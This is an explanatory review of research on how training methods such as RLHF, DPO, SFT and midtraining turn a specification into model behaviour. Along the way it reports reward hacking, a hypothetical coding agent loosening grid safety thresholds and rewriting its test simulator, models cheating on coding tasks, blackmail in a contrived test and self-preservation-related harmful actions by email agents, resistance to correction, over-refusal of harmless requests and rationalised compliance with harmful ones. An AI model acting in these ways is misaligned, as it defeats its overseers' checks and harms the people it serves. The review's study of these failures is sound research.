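Researchers often call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when it could happen. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise, switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

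One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and the robot never chooses rooms at random, the proxy is unhackable.

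But suppose the robot can also choose at random. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. If it cleans only the bedroom on half the days and does nothing on the others, it averages 0.5 on both measures, so the worse policy now has the higher proxy reward.

Their main theorem generalises this. When an agent can use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in those frequencies raises the value under one reward function and lowers it under the other. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the best on the proxy. Language models sample their responses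 from a probability distribution, so they are much closer to the theorem's setting than to the robot that always makes a definite choice.

The theorem also applies to two reward models derived from one specification. Unless they rank all policies alike, some changes to the policy would raise the reward under one model and lower it under the other.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is very strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only conflict involves behaviour that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but this possibility is no cause for concern. Hackability shows that a proxy could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train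 policies in controlled settings, then checking the policies before deployment.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) develops a definition closer to what developers worry about. It starts from proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the definition counts such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. A proxy can therefore differ from the specification on many policies without being hackable.

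### Leaving out part of the specification

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine proxies that omit some of the things people care about. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum. A robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there, because otherwise the robot could still reduce an omitted attribute to increase one in the proxy.

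Suppose a model divides 10 units of effort between helpfulness, h, and safety, s, and the specification scores the result as √h + √s. An even split gives the highest score, 2√5, or about 4.47. Starting from that split, one training method rewards only h and ends with h = 10 and s = 0, while another rewards only s and ends with h = 0 and s = 10. Both methods lower the score to √10, or about 3.16, though they produce opposite behaviour.

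The loss in this example has a limit because neither quantity can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must be impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states above any given level of value must be closed and bounded.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. If the value is −e^(−h) − e^(−s) and either quantity can go below zero, an even split scores about −0.01. Moving to h = 15 and s = −5 lowers the value to about −148, and h = 20 and s = −10 gives about −22,000.

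The argument requires the attributes to conflict. If being more helpful also made a model safer, a proxy for helpfulness could leave out safety without doing much harm. The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues until the proxy reaches its maximum.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider the less extreme case in which training still partly conveys the omitted qualities. They describe a model's behaviour with a number λ between 0 and 1. An unmeasured quality keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight, while a measured quality gets an additional weight of λ times its reward. They prove that the model will put too little effort into unmeasured qualities, at least when effort works the same way for every quality.

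In the example with h and s, suppose only h is measured, with a reward weight of 1. If λ is 0.5, the model sets h = 8 and s = 2, for a value of 4.24. If λ is 0.9, it sets them to about 9.9 and 0.1, for a value of 3.46. Wang and Huang say the result holds for RLHF, DPO and constitutional AI. But they assume λ is above zero for each method rather than deriving it from how the method works, so two methods with the same measurement gaps could still differ a lot in how much those gaps matter.

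They also expect the gaps to grow as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every tool and every pair adds one quality to check, 10 tools produce 55 qualities and 20 tools produce 210. Developers who check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 48% with 20.

A proxy can also fail by adding a reward for something that is only a means to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state to reach its final goal. The proxy rewards the final goal but also gives a small reward for the intermediate state. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time elsewhere, so it can get a higher average reward by staying in the intermediate state forever. Similarly, if a specification mentions user trust as a means to giving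 good advice, a grader who gives points for trust itself risks the same mistake.

### Pooling the choices of people who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model fits a single reward function to everyone's choices, so when raters disagree, the training method has to combine their preferences somehow. Developers may not realise they have chosen a way to combine them.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a population in which each person has their own values and follows their own Bradley–Terry model. They consider one prompt at a time and assume the policy can take any form. Without a KL constraint, RLHF and DPO then both pick the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons, which is the Borda rule from voting theory. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy no rival can beat on average, corresponds to a different voting rule called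 maximal lotteries.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and a specification requires the model to be honest and kind. Its answer could be blunt, tactful or vague. Sixty per cent of raters prefer blunt to tactful and tactful to vague. The other 40% prefer tactful to vague and vague to blunt. If their choices nearly always follow these preferences and every pair of answers comes up equally often, the results are as follows.

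| Response | Wins against blunt | Wins against tactful | Wins against vague | Share of all its comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tactful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

RLHF and DPO would choose the tactful response. Nash learning would choose the blunt one, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. Both choices are reasonable when the public is divided, and the specification "honest and kind" doesn't determine which is right.

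The result also depends on which responses the raters see. Without the vague response, the blunt one would have won 60% of its comparisons with the tactful one, so RLHF would have chosen the blunt response too. Adding an answer that almost nobody wants can therefore change which of the other two the model learns to give.

Gölz and colleagues compare the methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve to the average satisfaction the method achieves. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a number k describes how reliably people choose the option they like more. At k = 5, someone choosing between options worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

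If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about k/2, or 2.5 in this case, for some population. Nash learning roughly matches this lower bound for large k. RLHF's distortion is at least about k without a KL constraint. With one, it can grow exponentially in k, and it may have no upper bound if the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how badly RLHF serves a typical population. Average satisfaction is also another way to combine preferences, and a specification might instead give priority to people with the most at stake. But the results show that two teams can agree on the specification, the raters and the comparisons, and still train towards different targets wherever people disagree.

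### Whether limiting optimisation keeps a proxy useful

Maier and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the imperfections of training. They argue that no formal objective fully captures what developers want, so there is always a discrepancy between a model's score and its true quality. Earlier mathematical work by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and others suggests that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on whether the discrepancy or the true quality is more likely to be extremely large.

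The highest-scoring answer out of millions may have come first because it is exceptionally good or because the grader made an enormous mistake. Selecting for high scores remains useful if exceptional quality is more common than enormous mistakes. If the mistakes are more common, selecting harder eventually stops helping and can lower the true quality.

Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves out. Developers have no formula for true quality, so they can't tell in advance where optimisation will become harmful. The paper therefore recommends limiting how far developers optimise such systems, and warns that capable agents might otherwise resist correction.

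Part of this argument is much weaker than the rest, because the mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions and nobody has shown that language models belong to the harmful ones. Being unable to rule out a bad outcome also doesn't show that it will happen by default.

The strongest reply is that an imperfect proxy can be valuable if developers don't optimise it too hard. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain about what people want, some proxy within that limit, optimised to some degree, does better than the best policy chosen without knowing people's preferences or the environment. The theorem needs the mild condition that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others.

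The result is an existence proof, so developers can't learn from it which proxy to use or when to stop. The baseline is also low, because the paper compares an uninformed policy to a randomly initialised network.

The same paper supports Maier and colleagues on unlimited optimisation. Its example is a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid and earns rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. A sufficiently capable agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator. Marklund and colleagues prove that a reward function safe enough for such an agent must contain at least

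(1/p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the acceptable standard rises above what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal.

Whether the required amount of information is prohibitive, as the paper describes it, depends on the numbers. If p is one in a million, the acceptable standard is 0.5 and the arbitrary goal corresponds to 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits and the total is 2.3 million bits. Developers could collect that much, although it is roughly seven times the number of comparisons in the constitutional AI project if each comparison supplies one bit. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if safe outcomes are far rarer or p is far smaller. The main theorem assumes that learning about one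 outcome reveals nothing about any other. The paper relaxes this assumption by letting an agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and argues that the requirement could still be huge.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more practical condition for when limited optimisation helps. If the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the current state, and the robot doesn't waste resources, small improvements in the proxy also improve the true value. Developers can then update the proxy as priorities change. In the example with h and s, suppose a model starts with h = 1 and s = 9, where the true value is 4.00. Training on h alone raises the value to 4.47 at the even split, then lowers it to 4.00 at h = 9 and 3.16 at h = 10, so stopping early clearly helps. But if the model starts at the even split, any training on h alone lowers the value.

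*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall in true reward. Any such guarantee needs some limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward, since otherwise the two could be opposites from the start. Developers would have to justify that limit for a specification they can't write as a formula, which is the difficulty Maier and colleagues emphasise.

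Stopping short of the optimum is therefore a shortcoming when the training signal captures the whole specification, but it can be a safeguard when the signal omits part of it. Stopping short also makes different training signals harder to tell apart. Suppose two teams start with h = 1 and s = 9, and each can shift only 0.1 units of effort. The team that rewards only h ends with a value of 4.03, and the team that rewards only s ends with 3.97. Although the teams are training in opposite directions, their models behave almost identically because both are still close to the starting model.

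## Experiments that keep the data fixed and change the training algorithm

Experiments can show what a training method produces in practice, while the proofs about preference training mostly describe what it would produce under ideal conditions. In the simplest design, researchers run several algorithms on the same starting model and the same data, then compare the resulting models. Differences between these models can't come from the specification or from the people who interpreted it, but they can come from settings that researchers choose separately for each algorithm, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's parameters.

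### Tracking a model's stances through training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to values. The researchers started with 8,100 prompts about values, which people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset. They rephrased the prompts as questions and sampled 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. One of the 550 questions is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

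At regular points during training, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Averaging these probabilities for each topic gives the model's stance on it. If a model's support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 during a stage of training, its stance has drifted by 0.15. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of a sample of 25,000 answers.

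Bhatia and colleagues began with four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They ran SFT on each model with one of two public datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model.

The choice of dataset had a large effect. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These results reflect the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was designed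 to teach a position on immigration.

These scores measure what a model says, which is weak evidence about what it aims at. Of the 500 neutral WildChat conversations that the researchers examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model trained on them may be neutral on immigration because it has learned to avoid difficult questions. Similarly, Bhatia and colleagues link Alpaca's supportive answers to synthetic data's general tendency to be agreeable. The study also never gave a model a task in which it could act on a stance, such as helping to process visa applications, where two models with identical stances might behave very differently.

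### Ordinary preference data changes stances less

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two popular sets of preference comparisons, UltraFeedback and the data from Anthropic's early RLHF project. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization). SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It scores an answer by the answer's average log-probability per token, and its loss includes a target for how far the preferred answer should score above the rejected one.

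The paper describes the resulting changes as minimal, which is fair for some topics but not for others. On UltraFeedback, none of the algorithms changed any stance on abortion by more than 0.13. On climate change, however, PPO raised support for action by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27.

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that stances moved little because the comparisons contained little information about them. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same position and differed in style, tone or length. If both answers are neutral on abortion, for example, any algorithm can fit the comparison perfectly without changing the model's stance. Two algorithms that both leave a stance unchanged might therefore still affect it differently if the data contained information about it.

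*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models trained on normative frameworks that teams had written. On 50 of one team's own prompts, a model trained with SFT alone beat the untrained baseline on 64% and lost on 2%. A model that also went through DPO had the same record. Compared directly, the two trained models tied on 60% of prompts and split the rest almost evenly. Adding DPO made more difference for a second team. On prompts from other teams, its model with DPO won 40% of comparisons and its model without DPO won 22%.

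### Training on opposed answers

To test whether preference training could change a model's stances when the data consistently favoured one side, Bhatia and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of 9,453 prompts. For each prompt, a large Qwen model wrote one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. The researchers made two versions of the dataset, one with all the supportive answers labelled as preferred and one with all the opposing answers. They then trained the same models with PPO, DPO and SimPO. The table shows what happened to the smaller Llama model's stance on immigration after SFT on WildChat.

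| Algorithm | Change in support when supportive answers were preferred | Change in opposition when opposing answers were preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |

PPO hardly changed the model's stance on immigration in either direction. When the training data favoured opposition to immigration, the model's support fell by only 0.02. DPO changed the stance greatly, and SimPO had a modest effect in one direction and almost none in the other.

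Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values a model learns in SFT, while DPO amplifies the preferred stance if the model already leans that way and otherwise moves the model only partway toward it. Their results for other topics and models complicate both claims. On abortion, DPO raised support by 0.84 in one version and opposition by 0.90 in the other, so it moved the model about as far in either direction.

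PPO's stability also depended on the starting model. The researchers repeated the experiment with models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca. When opposing answers were preferred, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. It also moved the models further towards opposition than DPO on 8 of the 11 topics. (The paper prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models that started from Alpaca, which is almost certainly a copying error, so it is unclear which of the two models these figures describe.)

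### Different objectives, different penalties or unfinished training

DPO and PPO-based RLHF have the same optimum under the conditions of Rafailov and colleagues' proof, so a gap as large as 0.53 needs an explanation other than a difference in optima. Bhatia and colleagues suggest PPO's KL penalty as the cause. They varied the penalty's strength, beta, and found that PPO changed stances more when beta was smaller, as expected mathematically.

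But the penalty can't easily explain why PPO moved less than DPO, because PPO's penalty was weaker (a beta of 0.05, compared with 0.1 for DPO). At the optimum, the odds of one answer against another change by a factor of exp(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards. With a beta of 0.05, a difference of 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 7. If a model supported immigration in 40% of its answers and was neutral in the rest, this would raise its support to about 83%. A model whose support doesn't change is therefore probably far from its optimum, unless the reward model gave supportive and neutral answers almost exactly the same score.

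That is possible, because the dataset contained no neutral answers. The reward model was trained to compare support with opposition, but the WildChat model often produced neutral answers, which the reward model could score only by generalising. PPO also learns only from answers the policy generates during training, so if few of those answers take a side, PPO has few examples to reinforce. This would help explain why PPO had more effect on the models trained on Alpaca, whose answers took a side more often, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

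Bhatia and colleagues appear to describe the effect of beta in DPO backwards. They write that smaller values keep the policy closer to the reference model and that larger values permit stronger updates. In the DPO formula, the margin is beta times the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. To reach a margin of 3, the policy must change the log-odds by 30 if beta is 0.1 but by only 6 if beta is 0.5. Smaller values therefore let the policy move further from the reference model, as they do in RLHF.

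However, the researchers say that their experiments confirmed their account, and this could be true if training stopped early. The size of a DPO update depends on beta multiplied by the pair's weight, and this product starts at 0.05 when beta is 0.1 and at 0.25 when beta is 0.5. A larger beta can therefore push the policy harder at first, even though it would keep the policy closer to the reference model in the end. If larger values did produce more drift, the runs were probably still in this early phase. This may not be the full explanation, because the optimisers that developers normally use cancel much of the difference in update size.

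The learning rates are an even simpler reason for caution. Bhatia and colleagues ran all three algorithms for three passes through the data, but they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for DPO, 20 times the 0.0000005 they used for PPO and SimPO. They took each algorithm's settings from earlier work that recommended them, which is a reasonable way to compare typical recipes but a poor way to isolate the effect of the algorithms.

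SimPO is the only one of the three with a clearly different training objective, because it has no reference model. Bhatia and colleagues argue that it changes stances modestly because its updates fade once the preferred answer beats the rejected one by the target margin. But a pair that exactly reaches the target still has a weight of 0.5 in the update, the same weight every pair has at the start of DPO. Changing the target margin also made little difference to the results, which would be surprising if the target limited the drift. Running SimPO at DPO's learning rate would test this explanation better.

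The experiment shows that developers can't assume two preference-training recipes will have the same effect on a model's stances, even when both use the same comparisons. But it doesn't establish that PPO, DPO and SimPO aim at different stances, because all three losses favoured the answers labelled as preferred, and the differences in how far the models moved could come mostly from unfinished training.

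### What remains after tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove such differences in settings. The researchers compared eight algorithms that learn directly from a fixed set of comparisons, including DPO and SimPO. Every algorithm started from the same SFT model. The researchers tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each algorithm, then used the best combination. DPO's learning rate in *Value Drifts* was ten times the highest rate in this search.

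Two of the algorithms, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined SFT and preference training in one step and had no beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the two steps and added a beta to each loss. On a Reddit summarisation task, tuning beta instead of leaving it at its default of 1 raised ORPO's win rate by 7 percentage points and ASFT's by 43. Without that tuning, ASFT would have looked like a far worse algorithm.

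After tuning, seven of the eight algorithms had win rates between 90% and 93% on the summaries, and ASFT had 87%. On a broader range of requests, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results with every algorithm. With larger models, a difference remained between pairwise and pointwise algorithms. DPO, SimPO, ORPO and IPO are pairwise, which means their loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, so they push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately.

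The 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained with pairwise algorithms won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while those trained with pointwise algorithms won between 13.5% and 17.3%. If the grouping made no difference, all four pairwise algorithms would rank above all the pointwise ones only once in 70 times. The same separation appeared with a Mistral model. Whether an algorithm scored answers relative to a reference model made no consistent difference.

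Suppose a policy gives the preferred answer a score of 3 and the rejected answer a score of 1. If both scores rise by 1, a pairwise loss doesn't change, because the gap is still 2. A pointwise loss does change, because it also depends on the level of each score. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise algorithms use some of a model's limited capacity to adjust these levels, leaving less for difficult comparisons. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard tasks neither kind of algorithm does well, which would explain why their results differ mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

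DPO and SimPO are both pairwise methods, and they performed similarly once Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each one. This makes it more likely that the large gap between them in *Value Drifts* came from their settings. But the two studies measured different things. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured answer quality, mostly as judged by another language model, and two models with equal win rates could still take opposite positions on immigration. They also left out PPO and other methods in which the policy generates new answers during training.

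Models with similar scores can also differ internally. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with six algorithms on variants of UltraFeedback. For Llama, five of the six algorithms produced average scores between 6.2 and 6.6 out of 10 on a standard conversation benchmark. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using the model's internal activations. DPO made the two kinds of answer harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models. KTO, which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad, made them easier to separate, and PPO made little difference.

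A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, so these differences don't establish that the models have different aims. Llama scored 6.3 on the benchmark before any of this training, so the five algorithms may have produced similar scores mainly because none of them changed its behaviour much. The sixth algorithm, ORPO, reduced the score to 2.1. Its settings probably caused the drop, since ORPO was among the best algorithms in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison.

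### Supervised fine-tuning and the full Gemini pipeline

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) describes a comparison at commercial scale. The company's interpretability researchers fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

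The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- how often the model made the wrong choice in an ethical dilemma, and how often it seemed to know that it was being tested
- how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often it complied with harmful ones
- how often it cheated on a programming task that rewarded fast code
- how often it behaved in various undesirable ways in response to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users

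The SFT-only and production models had very similar results across these tests. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. They warn that the finding may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

The result agrees with *Value Drifts*, but it doesn't show that SFT and reinforcement learning produce the same result when given the same target. The production model includes the SFT stage, so the experiment compares part of a pipeline with the whole. One reader objected that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case a stronger version could have changed the results. Another pointed out that without scores for the pretrained models, nobody can tell how much SFT contributed. A third asked whether the SFT data and settings were exactly those used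 for the production models.

A follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), reverses the design by keeping the algorithm and prompts fixed and changing the source of the answers. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 prompts from the training data for Olmo 3, an open model. When trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. When trained on the answers originally used for Olmo, which came from two other models, it showed much less of either behaviour.

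About 7% of the prompts led to an answer that mentioned a date. When the researchers dropped these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the confusion about dates hardly changed. It largely disappeared when they kept the prompts but replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's. Two developers who use SFT on the same prompts could therefore give their models different traits by choosing different models to write the answers, even if both sets of answers pass a filter.

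### Whether reinforcement learning generalises better

If SFT and reinforcement learning teach a model different rules from the same task, they might produce equal scores in training and different behaviour elsewhere. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that this happens. In one of their tasks, a model has to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but the test instructions change their values to 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, a model learns to navigate city streets using directions such as "north" and then has to use directions such as "left".

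The researchers fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model until it could follow the task format, then trained it further with either SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same computing power for each. The table shows the results on the text versions of the tasks under the changed rules.

| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, share of hands solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
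| Navigation, share of steps correct | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) investigates what the fine-tuned models had learned, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the researchers trained models to move with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use the numbers 1 to 4. As expected, the SFT models did badly. The researchers then repeated the test with the new instructions but scored answers by the old rules, and the Sokoban models did almost as well as in training. They could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instructions.

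During training, "use the commands in the instructions" and "use up, down, left and right" had always led to the same answer, so nothing in the demonstrations favored the first rule. When Lin and colleagues replaced the commands with random words that changed from one example to the next, SFT models learned to use the commands in the instructions. They did much better with unfamiliar commands, and their scores in the fake test collapsed. Adding demonstrations with step-by-step reasoning also helped them with harder puzzles, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

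This doesn't completely remove the difference Chu and colleagues found. Their reinforcement learning also used one fixed rule, yet the model became better at following a new one, possibly because reinforcement learning tends to keep a model closer to its starting point. Lin and colleagues found that models usually followed the changed instructions early in SFT and lost this ability as training continued, so reinforcement learning may have preserved an ability that SFT destroyed. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning couldn't restore this ability after too much SFT.

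Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that the general question of whether SFT generalises has no single answer. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, worked-out reasoning, then tested them on other subjects. The outcome depended on three things:

- **Length of training.** After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had improved at mathematics but had gained little on some other tasks and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the base model on all of them. Performance on many tasks fell at first and then recovered, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.
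- **Quality of data.** Long reasoning with verified answers raised the same model's score on a programming benchmark from 37.5% to 55.1%. Short human solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered it to 20.4%.
- **Capability of the model.** The 14-billion-parameter model improved across many subjects, while a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. The smaller model seemed to copy the length of the reasoning without learning how to use it.

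Ren and colleagues compared SFT with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, using the same starting model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. The researchers don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computing power and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward.

The amount of data can also reverse the ranking. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), models trained on 500 examples solved 70% of problems on a mathematics benchmark with GRPO and 61% with SFT. With 7,500 examples, the GRPO score fell to 48% and the SFT score rose to 72%. Software bugs can distort the comparison too. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work finding that bugs in a training framework produced some of the apparent gains over the usual sequence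 of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

It is also hard to say what counts as the same data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning typically trains on several attempts at each problem, while SFT often trains on only one. In their experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a Qwen model's average score on other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse when it trained on one correct answer per problem. It did almost as well as reinforcement learning when it trained on the same number of correct answers, about 39,000, and equally well when the researchers added about 98,000 incorrect ones.

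The best SFT model did better than the model trained with reinforcement learning, but 90% of its training answers came from that reinforcement learning model. This shows that SFT can pass on an ability that generalises, though it doesn't show that SFT would have found the same solutions without those answers.

A model can also generalise in ways nobody intended. Ren and colleagues found that training on long mathematical reasoning made their models more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the training data had nothing to do with safety. The models would begin with a warning, conclude that the request had an educational purpose, and then answer it. This kind of rationalisation appeared in 67% of responses to harmful requests after training, compared with 6% for the base model. When the researchers trained on the same examples with only the short solutions, the figure was 31%.

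## Experiments that change how a specification is taught

Developers with a specification must first decide whether to train a model on text about it, on examples of behaviour that fits it, or on rewards for answers that satisfy it. Running different algorithms on the same data doesn't test this choice. Several experiments from 2026 compare these teaching methods, and others keep the method the same and change the specification.

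### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Li and colleagues designed model spec midtraining for cases in which demonstrations fit several values. Their simplest test uses conversations in which an assistant says which cheeses it prefers, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences would fit an assistant that values affordable things, one that values American things, or one that only has opinions about cheese. The conversations therefore don't determine which value a model should learn, just as the emeralds observed so far fit both "green" and Goodman's "grue".

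The researchers wrote two specifications, one attributing the preferences to affordability and the other to attachment to American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first specification and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. When they tested the models on subjects the conversations hadn't covered, the model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the model trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. A developer who looked only at the fine-tuning stage would have seen the same examples and training objective for both models.

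There are two possible explanations. The documents might change what a model learns from the cheese conversations, as Li and colleagues intended, or they might simply make the model more pro-American by themselves. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the documents without the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, which supports the first explanation. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured the combined effect as

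(score with both) − (score with cheese only) − (score with documents only) + (score with neither)

Suppose a model's pro-America score is 0.50 with neither kind of training, 0.55 with only the cheese conversations and 0.60 with only the documents. If training on both gives 0.65, the two effects simply add, and the result is zero. If it gives 0.80, the result is 0.15, so the documents have changed what the cheese conversations taught. The table shows what Baines and colleagues found, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

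| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160* |
| Gemma | 0.115* | 0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199* | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084* | 0.062* |

Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. Even a positive score can be misleading. OLMo scored 0.092 for America, but among the OLMo models with America documents, the one without cheese training was more pro-American. The 0.092 is positive only because cheese training lowered OLMo's pro-America score more on its own than it did in combination with the America documents.

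The replication has weaknesses too. It used one training run per condition, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four, and it lacked some of the original data and scoring code. Since seven of the twelve results are positive and none is clearly negative, documents can probably change what models learn from demonstrations. But developers can't yet predict for which models and values this will happen.

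### One specification taught by two routes

Li and colleagues' experiment on how a model regards its own replacement keeps the specification the same and changes how it is taught. The document explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending.

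One method trains the model only on conversations with reasoning, as in the supervised stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The other trains it on midtraining documents before those conversations. The table shows how often each model, acting as an email agent, took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None on this specification | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
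| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

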